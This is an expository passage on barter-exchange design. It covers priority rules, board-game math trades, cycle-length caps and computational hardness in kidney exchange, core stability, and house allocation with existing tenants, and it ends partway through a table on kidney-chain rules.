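A tie-break that seems fair can still be inconsistent. Suppose participant 1 would accept o2 or o3, and participants 2 and 3 both want o1. Participant 2 also lists o4, whose owner wants to keep it. The operator favours the shorter list because she feels that people with short lists have fewer chances, and she breaks any remaining tie by registration order. Participant 3 therefore trades with 1. If 2 deletes o4, the lists are equally long and 2 trades with 1 instead, because she registered before 3. This rule gives people a reason to shorten their lists, which will reduce the number of trades.

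Consistency does not prevent favours between friends. In the market of four, participant 1 can help participant 2 by deleting o3. The previous section proved that no individually rational and Pareto-efficient rule can always prevent such favours, and the proof also applies here because it used only lists that amount to yes or no.

### Choosing by priority

The operator can rank the participants, since ranking all conceivable outcomes is impractical. If the first participant trades in any of the largest outcomes, a priority rule keeps only those outcomes. It then does the same for the second participant among the outcomes that remain, and so on down the ranking.

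Aziz shows how to do this with the grid:

1. Find the largest possible total.
2. Delete the 0 in the first participant's row, so that she has to trade, and recalculate.
3. If the total is the same as before, leave the 0 out. If it has fallen, or no perfect matching exists any more, put the 0 back.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other participants in order.

Suppose that a fifth person who wants o1 joins the market of four, and that participant 2 would accept her item, o5. Two rings of three are now possible, one with 1, 3 and 4 and the other with 1, 2 and 5, but only one can go ahead because both need participant 1. If the priority order is 3, 2, 1, 4, 5, the operator first deletes 3's zero, and the total stays at 3. She then deletes 2's zero, but puts it back because 2 and 3 cannot both trade. She can delete the zeros of 1 and 4 but must keep 5's, so 1, 3 and 4 trade. If 2 had come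 before 3 in the order, the operator would have chosen the other ring.

A priority order determines who trades, but the same people can sometimes trade in different ways, and the program returns whichever way it finds. This can violate Hatfield's condition, so *Strategyproof Multi-Item Exchange Under Single-Minded Dichotomous Preferences* (Aziz, 2019) uses a looser one, weak consistency. If the set of possible outcomes shrinks but still includes one that leaves everyone exactly as satisfied as before, the rule must choose such an outcome, though the items people receive may differ. The proof above also works with this condition, because Anna cares only about whether she trades.

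Aziz proves that two kinds of priority rule meet this condition. One maximises the number of trades first and uses priority only to break ties. The other uses priority alone, so several people can lose their trades so that one person can trade. In the market of four, if participant 2 is first in the priority order, the priority-only rule selects her swap with 1, while the other rule still selects the ring.

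The operator can also compromise by giving some people's trades more weight. If she counts a trade by participant 2 as worth three ordinary trades, the swap scores 4 and the ring scores 3. Participants still cannot gain by lying if ties are broken consistently and the weight does not depend on what 2 puts on her list. The weight could suitably be based on waiting time. Roth and colleagues suggest that a kidney exchange might give priority to patients whose antibodies make a compatible kidney hard to find. A blood test can identify these patients.

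Exchanges that allow only swaps may have few alternatives to priority rules. *Strategyproof Voluntary Pairwise Exchange with Dichotomous Preferences* (Tsukamoto, 2026) finds that every efficient, strategy-proof and individually rational rule for such exchanges closely resembles a priority rule.

### Math trades

Board-game players use maximum-trade clearing in what they call math trades. A moderator announces the trade, and participants list the games they are offering. Once the list of offers closes, each owner writes a want list for each of her games, giving the item numbers of the games she would take for it. On BoardGameGeek she can do this by clicking on offers in an online tool. The moderator runs the program and publishes the results, and participants mail the traded games to their new owners.

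iSlaytheDragon's *Thank You Very Much, Mr. Roboto (A Guide to Math Trades)* advises traders that longer want lists are more likely to lead to a trade, but that they should be willing to make every trade they list. For anyone who really is indifferent among the games she would accept, this is the same as advising her to be honest.

Math trades usually run on TradeMaximizer, a program Chris Okasaki wrote in about 2007. He explains in *What the heck is a math trade?* that earlier programs ran for hours or days and could still miss trades. TradeMaximizer finds the largest possible number of trades, and took less than a minute for the biggest math trade up to March 2008. *Trading cycles for board games* (2025) points out that math trades therefore do not use top trading cycles.

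| Trade | Items offered | Items traded | Rings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board games, the largest up to March 2008 | 2,320 | 994 (43%) | 7, the longest with 920 items |
| Geocoins (collectable tokens) | 1,437 | 673 (47%) | 4, the longest with 501 items |
| Board games, a small trade in 2014 | 151 | 23 (15%) | 6, the longest with 6 items |

The 994 games in the first trade belonged to at most 316 people, because many traders offer more than one game. A later section covers the complications this causes.

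Bull Nakano (2014), in *Hell Comes to Shelf Toads SUBMISSIONS CLOSED WANTS DUE!*, published every want list from the small trade, so we can see why so few games changed hands. The owners of 20 games listed nothing they would accept in exchange. Another 59 want lists included the same copy of HeroQuest, which only one person could get.

Many outcomes can tie for the most trades. TradeMaximizer chooses among them first by minimising the total "cost" of the trades, which made no difference in the geocoin trade because each one had a cost of 1. The program can then repeat the calculation in random ways and keep the solution with the shortest rings, so that fewer people lose their trades if someone drops out. In the 2014 trade, the first solution had a ring of 21 and a swap. After 100 repetitions, the longest ring had six games. Other moderators use the repetitions to increase the number of people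 who trade at least one item. Since the program examines only a random sample of the solutions, neither method is certain to find the best one, and the consistency proof does not strictly apply. But a trader could hardly predict how a false list would affect the sample.

### What goes wrong when traders rank their lists

The cost criterion lets a moderator take rankings into account. In the 2014 trade, Bull Nakano asked people to list games from most to least wanted. A first choice cost 1, a second choice 2, and so on. The 23 trades had a total cost of 97, so on average people got something between their fourth and fifth choice. Three of the trades gave an owner a first choice, and one gave an owner a fifteenth choice.

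Once people care which item they get, the honesty proof fails at its first step. That step assumes that a participant who trades has nothing more to gain, but the person who got her fifteenth choice would gain from getting a higher one. The conflict between more trades and honesty we saw in a market of three also arises in these real lists. We can check this by treating each game as a separate participant and leaving all the other lists unchanged.

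The owner of Blackbeard got her eleventh choice, an expansion for Talisman. Her first choice was unavailable because its owner would not trade it for anything, and her second was Through the Ages. If she had ended her list there, she would have got Through the Ages, because the program could then have made 22 trades by giving it to her but only 21 if she kept Blackbeard. The exchange would have made one fewer trade in total than it did with her full list.

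The same trick would have failed for the owner of a Star Wars X-Wing starter set. Her first choice was HeroQuest and she got her tenth, Steam Park. If she had listed only HeroQuest, the program could have made at least 18 trades without her set but no more than 17 with it, so she would have kept her set. Want lists went to the moderator by private message, so neither owner could have known whether the trick would work for her. Nine of the lists in this trade contained only HeroQuest. Their owners may have been trying the same trick or may have wanted nothing else, and a moderator cannot tell which.

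Ranking also lets people exaggerate how strongly they prefer one item to another. In TradeMaximizer, a semicolon in a want list adds a penalty to every item after it, which is 9 unless the moderator changes the setting. Suppose participants 1 and 2 both rank o3 first and o4 second, and the owners of o3 and o4 would accept either participant's game. All four trade either way, and the total penalty is the same whether 1 or 2 gets o3. If 1 puts a semicolon after o3, giving her o4 raises the total by 9, so the program gives her o3. If 2 does the same, the totals are equal again. Nobody used a semicolon in the 2014 trade.

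### Asking for rankings or for yes and no

Asking only for yes or no does not remove these incentives. Blackbeard's owner would have had the same reason to leave her lower choices off a yes/no form, because the program already puts the number of trades ahead of the rankings. A yes/no list avoids these incentives when people are really indifferent among the items they would accept.

The first section gave one reason to doubt this for kidneys, and doctors also disagree about how much tissue matching matters. Roth and colleagues report that the American surgeons they worked with saw little difference in survival between closely and loosely matched kidneys from compatible living donors, but also cite a "European" view that a closer match helps.

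The alternative is to ask for rankings and use top trading cycles (TTC), which makes honesty safe but usually leads to fewer trades. On the 2014 lists, again with each game as a separate participant, TTC trades 14 of the 23 games that TradeMaximizer traded, and no others. Ten of the 14 owners would have got the same game either way. Under TTC, two would have moved up by one place on their lists and two by nine, including the owner of the X-Wing set, who would have got HeroQuest. The other nine games that TradeMaximizer traded would not have found a new owner. The comparison is rough, because people might have written different lists if they had known that TTC would clear them.

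For a hobby exchange, nine extra trades seem worth more than better games for four people. The operator of a housing exchange might decide differently, since a family that gets its tenth choice has to live there for years.

An operator who is unsure whether to use a yes/no list or rankings can survey some likely participants before she designs the form. She can ask whether they would rather get the last item on their list for certain, or have a nine-in-ten chance of getting their favourite and otherwise keep their own item. If most would take the last item, the differences in how much they value the listed items are small enough for a yes/no list, and she can maximise the number of trades. If most would take the gamble, she should ask for rankings.

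## Limiting the length of trading cycles

One ring in the largest math trade in the previous section contained 920 items. Board-game owners can tolerate a ring that long because someone who forgets to post a game lets down only the person who was due to receive it. In many other exchanges, one withdrawal cancels the whole ring. If a family in a holiday-home exchange decides to stay at home, the family that was going to use its house has nowhere to go and stays at home too, and so on around the ring.

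Suppose each participant has a one-in-ten chance of withdrawing, independently of the others. The probability that a trade goes ahead is then 81% (0.9²) for a swap, 73% for a ring of three and 28% for a ring of twelve. If twelve people could trade either in six swaps or in a single ring, on average 9.7 of them would receive an item through the swaps but only 3.4 through the ring.

Kidney exchanges have another reason to keep rings short. Nobody can sign a binding contract to donate an organ, so a donor could back out once her relative has a new kidney. Surgeons therefore carry out all the operations in a ring at the same time. Abraham and colleagues estimate that a ring of k patients needs between 3k and 6k doctors, about 4k nurses and almost 2k operating rooms, so a ring of ten may need 60 doctors.

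Most programmes therefore cap the length of cycles, typically at between two and five, according to *Computing Balanced Solutions for Large International Kidney Exchange Schemes* (2023). *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs* (2024) reports that Norway, Denmark, Sweden and France allow only two-way swaps, while the UK allows rings of up to three. Emek and Shpiro see an advantage in a cap of three for holiday homes. Each family deals with everyone else in its ring, because it stays in one family's home and hosts the other, so if someone cancels, the others at least know who it was.

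An operator can also favour short rings within the cap. *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (Barkel, Colley and colleagues, 2025) describes how Spain's programme does this. The programme first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then splits them into as many separate exchanges as it can. Next, it looks for exchanges that can partly go ahead if someone drops out. Suppose 1 gets 2's item, 2 gets 3's and 3 gets 1's, but 2 would also accept 1's item. If 3 drops out, 1 and 2 can still swap.

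### Swaps only

When wish lists are yes/no and cycles are capped at two participants, we can draw a line between any two participants who would accept each other's items. The operator then chooses as many lines as possible without putting anyone on two of them. Roth, Sönmez and Ünver pointed out in 2005 that this is the maximum matching problem, which has a fast exact solution.

Suppose that 2 and 3 are due to swap while 1 and 4 are left out. If there is also a line between 1 and 2 and another between 3 and 4, the operator can replace the middle swap with the two outer ones, and all four trade. The same method works on longer paths that start and end with someone left out and alternate between unused and used lines. Dropping the used lines on such a path and using the others adds one swap. If no such path exists, the set of swaps is as large as possible. Edmonds's matching algorithm finds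 these paths quickly even in large markets.

Switching a path brings in the two people at its ends and drops nobody. So if a set of swaps is not the largest possible, it is not Pareto efficient, because the operator could help two people without hurting anyone. All Pareto-efficient outcomes therefore have the same number of trades. The previous section compared rules that put the number of trades first with rules that use priority alone. With swaps only, the operator doesn't need to choose between them, because using priority alone never reduces the number of trades. People also can't gain by lying about their wish lists, by the consistency proof in that section.

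### How much a third participant adds

Rings of three can produce more transplants than swaps alone, as an example with blood types shows. A type O donor can give to anyone, A can give to A and AB, B can give to B and AB, and AB only to AB. Suppose an AB patient has an O donor whose tissue type does not suit her. She could swap with an O patient whose donor is A, which makes two transplants. If there is also an A patient with a B donor, three transplants are possible, with the O donor giving to the O patient, the A donor to the A patient and the B donor to the AB patient. With swaps only, the A patient would have to find someone else, most likely a B patient with an A donor.

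Abraham and colleagues simulated kidney exchanges of different sizes and compared allowing only swaps with allowing rings of any length. The difference is the most that rings of three could add to swaps. The figures are averages over ten markets of each size.

| Patients | Transplants, swaps only | Transplants, any length | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 40 | 53 | 13 (33%) |
| 500 | 258 | 279 | 21 (8%) |
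| 1,000 | 535 | 561 | 26 (5%) |
| 5,000 | 2,530 | 2,590 | 60 (2%) |
| 10,000 | 5,470 | 5,590 | 120 (2%) |

Longer cycles matter most in small exchanges. In a pool of thousands, most patients who can trade can do so in a two-way swap. National programmes are much closer to the top of the table than the bottom.

Most of the gain from allowing longer cycles comes from raising the cap from two to three. Emek and Shpiro summarise a 2007 paper in which Roth, Sönmez and Ünver studied exchanges where blood types determine who can donate to whom. Raising the cap from two to three increased transplants dramatically, raising it to four increased them much less, and raising it further added nothing.

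We can see roughly why four is enough. There are only four blood types, so in a ring of five or more, two patients must have the same type. If these two swap the kidneys they were due to receive, the ring splits into two shorter rings with the same number of transplants. We can repeat this until no ring has more than four patients. The argument needs more care when a swap would match a patient with her own donor, who may be unsuitable for a reason other than blood type.

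Real patients also differ in tissue type, so a higher cap may help more than this model implies. Using data from the UK programme, Manlove and O'Malley found in 2014 that raising the cap from three to four could increase the number of transplants, as Barkel and colleagues report. In the UK figures in the first section, rings of three account for 172 of the 292 transplants in rings. Under a cap of two, some of these patients could have traded in swaps instead, so not all 172 transplants would necessarily have been lost.

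### Why the problem becomes hard at three

The fast methods for swaps and for rings of any length both fail when the cap on ring length is three or more but still rules out some rings. Abraham and colleagues proved that the problem is then NP-hard. Their proof starts from a puzzle known to be hard, which is to decide whether a hospital with equal numbers of surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists can divide them all into trios from a given list. Each trio on the list has one of each, and its members are willing to work together.

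We can turn this puzzle into a barter exchange with a cap of three. Each member of staff becomes a participant. For each trio on the list, we add nine more: a stand-in for each of its three members, and two helpers for each member. The wish lists allow only two kinds of trade:

- The three stand-ins for a trio can trade with one another in a ring.
- A member's two helpers can trade in a ring with either the member or her stand-in.

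If a trio works together, its members trade with their helpers and the stand-ins trade with one another. If it doesn't, each stand-in trades with the helpers instead. A trio cannot be partly used, because if only one member traded with her helpers, her stand-in would have nobody to trade with. So everyone in the exchange can trade if and only if the hospital can put everyone in a trio. A fast method for clearing every such exchange would therefore solve the puzzle.

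### What integer programming can do

NP-hardness is about the worst case, and real exchanges are usually much easier. The standard approach is integer programming. The program lists every ring c that the cap allows and gives it a variable x_c, which is 1 if the ring trades and 0 if not. It then solves this problem:

maximise the sum of length(c) · x_c over all rings c

subject to: for each participant, the x_c of the rings that contain her add up to at most 1.

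The solver first allows fractions of rings, which makes the problem easy. Suppose the possible rings are 1-2-3, 3-4-5 and 5-6-1. Any two share a participant, so only one ring can go ahead, and three people trade. With fractions, the solver can use half of each ring, for a total of 4.5 people. It then solves two cases, one in which the first ring trades and one in which it doesn't. The best total is 3 in both cases, so 3 is the maximum. On a large market the solver may have to split the problem many times, but it can use the fractional totals to discard most of the cases.

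The number of rings can be a bigger problem than the splitting. In the simulations by Abraham and colleagues, a market of 100 patients had about 2,800 rings of two or three patients, one of 1,000 had 3.3 million and one of 5,000 had 360 million. Their program starts with a small selection of rings and adds others only when they might improve the solution. It could clear markets of 10,000 patients in 2007, and the Alliance for Paired Donation, an American kidney exchange, used it every two weeks.

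Newer formulations avoid listing the rings. In one described by Barkel and colleagues, each variable represents a participant receiving a particular item at a particular step of a ring, which is identified by its lowest-numbered participant. If participant 2 gets 3's item, 3 gets 4's and 4 gets 2's, these are steps one, two and three of the ring that starts at participant 2. With this formulation, the number of variables grows much more slowly as the cap rises.

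Barkel and colleagues tested 49 methods on 4,320 simulated markets with between 50 and 1,000 patient-donor pairs and cycle-length caps from three to six, limiting each run to one hour. The runs took more than ten years of computing time, or about 25 minutes each on average, so the choice of method still matters at these sizes. For comparison, the UK's matching runs included 1,897 pairs over six years. An operator with a few hundred participants and a cap of three can probably get an exact answer.

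Finding the maximum number of trades doesn't by itself ensure that participants do best by being honest. Several outcomes may reach that maximum, and a solver returns whichever it finds first. The operator can break ties consistently with the priority method from the previous section, but this requires solving a hard problem once for every participant. If the solver runs out of time on any of these problems, the method no longer guarantees that honesty is the best strategy.

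### Rules that are always fast

Emek and Shpiro look for rules that are fast on every market and still strategy-proof, but such a rule may find fewer trades than the optimum. They measure this loss by the approximation ratio, which is the worst-case ratio of the largest possible number of trades to the number the rule finds.

Their simplest rule is greedy. The operator fixes an order of all conceivable rings, with swaps first, then rings of three, and so on up to the cap k. She goes down the order and carries out each ring that the wish lists allow, unless one of its members has already traded.

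The greedy rule always makes at least 1/k as many trades as the best outcome. Every ring in the best outcome shares a member with some greedy ring that came no later in the order, because otherwise the rule would have added it. A greedy ring with m members can block at most m rings of the best outcome, one for each member, and each of those has at most k members. So for every m trades the rule makes, the best outcome has at most mk.

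The loss can be this large. Suppose people 1 and 2 can swap, but 1 could also trade in a ring with 3 and 4, and 2 in a ring with 5 and 6. With a cap of three, the greedy rule makes the swap and leaves out four people, although all six could have traded.

A better rule revises its choices. Emek and Shpiro's local search starts with no trades and makes one of two changes at a time:

1. It adds a ring whose members are all still without a trade.
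2. If it can't do that, it removes up to q rings and puts others in their place, provided that everyone who was already trading still trades and at least one more person does.

In the market of six, the search may begin with the swap between 1 and 2. It can then replace the swap with the two rings of three, because 1 and 2 still trade. Emek and Shpiro prove that the approximation ratio is at most k − 1 + 1/q. With a cap of three, this bound is 2 + 1/q, so the operator can bring it as close to 2 as they like by increasing q.

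Honesty is safe because the search never drops anyone from its solution. Suppose Anna is left out when she submits her true list. Then she was not part of the solution at any stage. If she deletes some items from her list, only rings that contain her disappear, and the search did not use any of those. Every change it made is still possible, and no new changes appear. If the operator considers the possible changes in a fixed order, the search therefore makes the same changes again, and Anna is still left out. If she trades when she is honest, she has nothing more to gain.

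If the search could drop people, Anna might be included for a while and then lose her place. By hiding the ring she was in at first, she could redirect the search and perhaps end up with a trade.

But the same restriction can stop the search before it finds the best solution. Suppose the possible rings are 1-2-3, 2-4-5 and 3-6-7, and the search starts with the first. The other two rings together would let six people trade, but participant 1 would lose her item, so the search stops with only three people trading. Emek and Shpiro study a broad class of local searches, which add a ring whenever they can and otherwise change only a small part of the solution at a time. They prove that no strategy-proof rule in this class has a ratio below k − 1.

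The proof about Anna covers only deletions. She might instead add an unwanted item, enter the search through a ring she doesn't want, and hope that a later change moves her to one she does. To deter this, Emek and Shpiro have the operator discard the result with a tiny probability and instead carry out a single ring drawn at random from those the lists allow, so anyone who adds an unwanted item risks receiving it.

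For a cap of three, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Approximation ratio | Fast on every market | Honesty safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact optimum with consistent tie-breaking | 1 | No | Yes |
| Greedy rule | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Local search that drops nobody | just above 2 | In theory | Yes |
| Best approximation in the survey by Barkel and colleagues | just above 1.5 | In theory | Not guaranteed |

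"In theory" means that the running time is a fixed power of the number of participants, but that power can be very high. For a ratio of 2.5, the local search needs q = 2 and may have to consider sets of up to six rings. A market of 2,800 rings has more than 10¹⁷ such sets. A program can skip most of them, but the exact method seems better for any exchange that a solver can handle. The greedy rule is a reasonable fallback for larger exchanges, especially since the simulated kidney markets lose so little at that size when limited to swaps.

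### When participants prefer short rings

Participants may prefer shorter rings, which we have ignored so far. A longer ring is more likely to collapse, and two families who swap homes may like knowing that each is looking after the other's. Suppose the cap is three, a trade in a swap is worth 1 to each participant, and a trade in a ring of three is worth x, which is less than 1. With the one-in-ten chance of withdrawal from the start of this section, x is 0.9, because a ring of three goes ahead 73% of the time and a swap 81% of the time.

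The operator now wants to maximise the total value of the trades. Emek and Shpiro prove that no strategy-proof rule can have an approximation ratio below the larger of 3x and 1.5x + 1, even with unlimited computing time.

The market of six gives the first of these numbers. Participants 1 and 2 can swap, for a total value of 2, or each can join a separate ring of three, for a total of 6x. Suppose 1 and 2 list only each other's items. A rule with a finite ratio must let them swap, because otherwise nobody trades. If participant 1 then submits her full list, a strategy-proof rule must still give her the value of 1 she could get with the short list, and only the swap does that. The same argument applies when participant 2 then submits her full list, so the rule still chooses the swap and the ratio is 6x/2 = 3x.

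For the second number, we add a participant 7 who could swap with 2 or join her own ring of three with 8 and 9. Participant 2 can't swap with both 1 and 7, so the rule leaves out at least one of these swaps. Suppose it leaves out the swap between 2 and 7; otherwise, we exchange the roles of 1 and 7. Now let 7 shorten her list to 2's item. The rule still can't let her swap with 2, or she would have gained by shortening her list.

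Participant 2 could guarantee a swap with 1 by deleting 7's item from her list, which would restore the market of six. She must therefore also get a swap when she reports her full list, and it has to be with 1. The total value is then 2. If 2 had swapped with 7 while 1 traded in her own ring of three, the total would have been 2 + 3x, which is larger by a factor of (2 + 3x)/2 = 1 + 1.5x.

| Value of a three-way trade (x) | 3x | 1.5x + 1 | Lowest possible ratio |
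| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.35 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

The operator can achieve these ratios by arranging as many swaps as possible, and then as many rings of three as possible among the people who are left. The second step is NP-hard, but when x is above two-thirds, Emek and Shpiro's fast rule does just as well in the worst case. It chooses the swaps greedily and then uses the local search for the rings of three.

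If x is exactly 1, the operator can find the optimum and nobody gains by lying, but if x is 0.99, no strategy-proof rule can guarantee much more than a third of the optimal value. The guarantee drops so sharply because strategy-proofness forbids even tiny gains from lying. An operator who thinks that participants barely care about length might ignore the difference and maximise the number of trades. In the market of six with x = 0.9, that gives a total value of 5.4 instead of 2. Participants 1 and 2 could each gain 0.1 if they both hid their longer rings, but few people would bother.

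### Ranked lists under a cap

With ranked lists, a cap rules out top trading cycles (TTC), because a TTC ring can contain everybody. Ekici and Yenmez show that, under the cap, no strategy-proof replacement can meet their three weak demands about individuals and pairs. As an earlier section explained, TTC is the only strategy-proof rule that meets these demands. Any such rule would therefore have to carry out a ring of k + 1 people who each want the next one's item most, which a cap of k forbids. The result holds for any cap below the number of participants and doesn't assume that the rule is efficient.

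If only swaps are allowed, a market of three is enough to show the problem:

| Participant | Wish list, best first |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | o2, o3, o1 |
| 2 | o3, o1, o2 |
| 3 | o1, o2, o3 |

Suppose 1 and 2 swap. Participant 2 gets her second choice and 3 keeps her own item, so 2 and 3 would both do better by swapping with each other. Similarly, whichever two participants swap, one of them and the participant left out would both do better by swapping with each other. The core is therefore empty, even though nobody's list contains a tie.

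If the cap allows only swaps, even an operator who ignores such complaints cannot find a rule that is strategy-proof, individually rational and efficient among the allowed assignments. An efficient rule has to choose one of the three swaps. The market looks the same from each participant's position, so we can suppose that the rule chooses the swap between 1 and 2.

Now suppose participant 3 deletes o1 and lists only o2. If the rule is strategy-proof, she can't get o2, because she keeps her own item when she reports her true list and would therefore gain by lying. The only other possible swap is between 1 and 2, so the rule chooses it again, and 2 gets o1. But in this new market, 2 can delete o1 from her list. The only remaining swap is then between 2 and 3, so an efficient rule must carry it out, and 2 gets her first choice, o3. Participant 2 has gained by lying, so the rule is not strategy-proof.

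### What an operator can still promise

Ekici and Yenmez point out that their result doesn't apply when patients are indifferent among compatible kidneys. When participants only mark each item yes or no, an operator with enough computing time can cap the length of cycles and arrange as many trades as the cap allows, without giving anyone a reason to lie.

There is also a good rule for swaps when all participants rank the items they would accept in the same order. Kidney patients, for example, might all prefer a younger donor and differ only in which donors are compatible. The operator already knows the order, so she needs only a yes/no list from each participant. The owner of the best item goes first. Among the participants whose items she would accept and who would accept hers, she swaps with the one who has the best item. Both leave, and the owner of the best remaining item goes next. Anyone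 who has no possible partner when her turn comes keeps her own item.

Honesty is safe for Anna while she waits for her turn. Her list can affect the earlier swaps only if one of the choosers picks her, and then she gets the best item still on the market, so she has no reason to refuse it. Otherwise, she gets the best item available to her when she chooses. She could attract an earlier chooser by adding that person's item to her list, but she would then receive an item she doesn't want. The circular preferences in the market of three can't arise under a common order. In that market, participant 1 prefers o2 to o3 and participant 2 prefers o3 to o1, so a common order would require participant 3 to prefer o2 to o1, but she prefers o1.

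The rule is also efficient among swaps, but like TTC it may leave out people who could have traded. In the first section's market of four, for example, it lets 1 and 2 swap and leaves out the other two.

If tastes vary more widely, the operator could randomly divide the participants into groups of k before opening the lists, then run TTC within each group. This is strategy-proof and individually rational, and it respects the cap. But with 99 participants in groups of three, a participant has only a 2% chance of being grouped with the owner of her favourite item, so most trades would be lost.

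### Staying close to the core

The remaining option is to give up strict strategy-proofness and choose an assignment that few groups would object to. To look for one, the program needs each participant's preferences over rings. *Novel Integer Programming models for the stable kidney exchange problem* (2020) derives these from each participant's ranked list of kidneys. She prefers the ring that brings her the kidney she ranks higher, and is indifferent between two rings if she ranks the kidneys they bring her equally.

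For each ring the cap allows, the operator can then add a condition to the integer program requiring that at least one member receive an item she likes at least as much as the one the ring would give her. This is Shapley and Scarf's looser test for the core, applied only to groups that could trade under the cap. Among the assignments that pass, the program picks one with the most trades. If none passes, it can instead minimise the number of rings whose members would all gain. Biró and colleagues report that Klimentova and co-authors studied the trade-off between this number and the number of transplants.

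With a cap of three, deciding whether any assignment passes the test is NP-hard. Checking a proposed assignment is much easier. *Stability in Barter Exchange Markets* (Gupta, Panolan and colleagues, 2018) gives a method whose running time grows with the cap times the square of the number of wishes. For 1,000 participants with 20 wishes each, that is about a billion steps, or roughly a second on an ordinary computer. An operator can therefore at least find out whether a proposed assignment would give some ring of participants a reason to complain. The method also works when families care about who stays in their house.

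A cap also weakens the guarantee that a participant never loses when her item becomes more popular. Biró and colleagues give an example with swaps only:

| Participant | Wish list before | Wish list after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | o2, o3, o1 | the same |
| 2 | o4, o1, o2 | the same |
| 3 | o4, o3 | o1, o4, o3 |
| 4 | o3, o2, o4 | the same |

At first, the core contains only one assignment, in which participant 1 swaps with participant 2 and participant 3 swaps with participant 4. This gives participant 1 her first choice. Then participant 3 comes to like participant 1's item, o1, best. The old assignment is still in the core, but so is one in which 1 swaps with 3 and 2 swaps with 4. If the operator chooses the new assignment, participant 1 gets her second choice only because participant 3 started to want her item.

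Biró and colleagues measured how often this happens in simulated markets that resemble the pools of kidney programmes. They cleared each market under several rules, with and without a cap. Some rules chose assignments from the core or a close variant of it. Others maximised the number of transplants, or a weighted total that also reflects their quality. For each rule, they counted how often a patient lost out because her donor became more attractive. They also measured how many transplants were lost by using the core-based rules without a cap, and estimated how many patients could have got a better kidney under the other rules.

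The core-based rules harmed patients in this way far less often, but still sometimes did. According to the abstract of the 2023 version, reprinted on the blog that published *Trading cycles for board games*, this was still true with a cap, and the loss of efficiency was small. This is encouraging for programmes that want patients to bring the best donors they can. The simulations changed how attractive a donor was but did not test false lists, so they don't show that patients would rank donors honestly under a cap. The small loss of efficiency may also be particular to kidneys, where blood and tissue types largely determine who can trade with whom. Tastes vary more freely in an exchange of houses or games, so an operator should run both kinds of rule on her own past lists before relying on this result.

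## Participants with several items, or with none

So far each participant has brought exactly one item. University housing is different, because new students arrive without a room and the rooms of last year's graduates have no owner. Returning students already have a room, and some want a different one.

Sönmez and Ünver describe the usual procedure at Carnegie Mellon, Duke, Michigan, Northwestern and Pennsylvania in *House Allocation with Existing Tenants*. A student with a room either keeps it or gives it up and enters a lottery. Entrants pick from the available rooms in a random order. A student who enters may get a worse room than the one she gave up, so some students stay where they are even though they want to move. As evidence of the resulting waste, Chen and Sönmez (2002) cite Michigan, where students trade leases in a restricted market after the lottery.

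### You request my house, I get your turn

Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (1999), in *House allocation with existing tenants*, proposed a rule that removes this risk. The operator puts everyone in a line, at random or by seniority, and the person at the front asks for her favourite remaining room:

1. If the room is vacant, she gets it and leaves.
2. If the room belongs to someone who is still in line, that tenant moves to the front and asks first.
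3. If the requests form a ring, everyone in the ring gets the room she asked for and leaves. A tenant who asks for her own room is a ring of one.

Here is an example with two tenants, two newcomers and two vacant rooms, o3 and o4. Each tenant's list stops at her own room.

| Participant | Has | Wish list, best first | Receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | o1 | o2, o1 | o2 |
| 2 | o2 | o3, o2 | o3 |
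| 3 | nothing | o1, o3, o4, o2 | o1 |
| 4 | nothing | o3, o4, o1, o2 | o4 |

Suppose the order is 3, 4, 1, 2. Participant 3 asks for o1, so participant 1 moves ahead of her. Participant 1 asks for o2, so participant 2 moves ahead of them both and takes o3. Participant 1 then gets o2, and participant 3 gets o1. Participant 4 would have liked o3 but takes o4. If participant 2 had wanted o1 most, participants 1 and 2 would have swapped, and participant 3 would have had to choose again.

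Under the ordinary lottery with the same order, participant 2 would have received o4 if both tenants had entered. If both had kept their rooms to be safe, participant 3 would have taken o3 and participant 4 would have taken o4. Participants 1, 2 and 3 could then all have done better by trading in a ring.

The new rule is individually rational, because nobody can take a tenant's room before the tenant has a chance to claim it. To see why it is also Pareto efficient and strategy-proof, we can describe it as top trading cycles (TTC) in which the first person in line temporarily holds all the vacant rooms. In the example, 3 holds o3 and o4. She points at 1, and 1 points at 2. Since 2 wants o3, she points at 3. The three trade in a ring, and o4 passes to 4.

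The TTC proofs now apply because everyone in a ring still gets her favourite of the remaining rooms. A participant who waits keeps every room she holds and may receive more, so she can still get any room that was within her reach. The next section describes Chen and Sönmez's laboratory test of the rule.

A simpler method is to give each newcomer a vacant room at random and then run TTC as usual. This also has all three properties, but Sönmez and Ünver proved that it is equivalent to putting the newcomers at the front of the line in random order. In the example, participants 1 and 2 can move only if 3 receives o3, which has a 50% chance, whereas both are certain to move if the tenants come first in line. Sönmez and Ünver note that most universities want to favour existing tenants, so the simpler method would do the opposite of what these universities intend.

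### Chains of kidney donations

More of the UK's exchange transplants come from chains than from rings (see the figures in the first section). A chain starts with an altruistic donor, who gives a kidney to a patient and asks for nothing in return. That patient's own donor gives to the next patient, and so on. The last donor usually gives to someone on the waiting list for kidneys from deceased donors.

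Surgeons don't have to operate on everyone in a chain at once, because each patient can receive a kidney before her donor gives one. If a donor backs out, the patients further along lose the transplant they expected, but they still have their own donors and can try again. If the operations in a ring were done at different times, at least one donor would have to give a kidney before the donor's own patient received one.

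With yes/no lists, the operator can treat the altruistic donor as a participant who accepts any kidney on behalf of the waiting list. The chain then becomes a ring, and the methods of the previous two sections apply.

Ranked lists need a new rule, and Roth, Sönmez and Ünver (2004) designed one in *Kidney Exchange* for list exchanges, in which a patient's donor gives a kidney to a stranger and the patient gets priority on the waiting list. Under their top trading cycles and chains rule, each patient points at her favourite remaining kidney, or at the waiting list if she prefers that. The operator first carries out all the rings. Once no rings are left, the arrows from each remaining patient form a chain to the waiting list. These chains can overlap, so the operator has to choose one.

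Everyone in the chosen chain gets what she points at, but nobody in it takes the kidney of the donor at its start. The operator can give this kidney to the waiting list immediately or keep it available for later rounds. Sönmez and Ünver (2011), in *Matching, Allocation, and Exchange of Discrete Resources*, summarise what the 2004 paper proved about five versions of the rule:

| Chain the operator chooses | Kidney at the start of the chain | Efficiency guaranteed | Honesty safe |
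| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The shortest chains | Goes to the waiting list | No | Yes |
| The longest chain | Goes to the waiting list | No | No |
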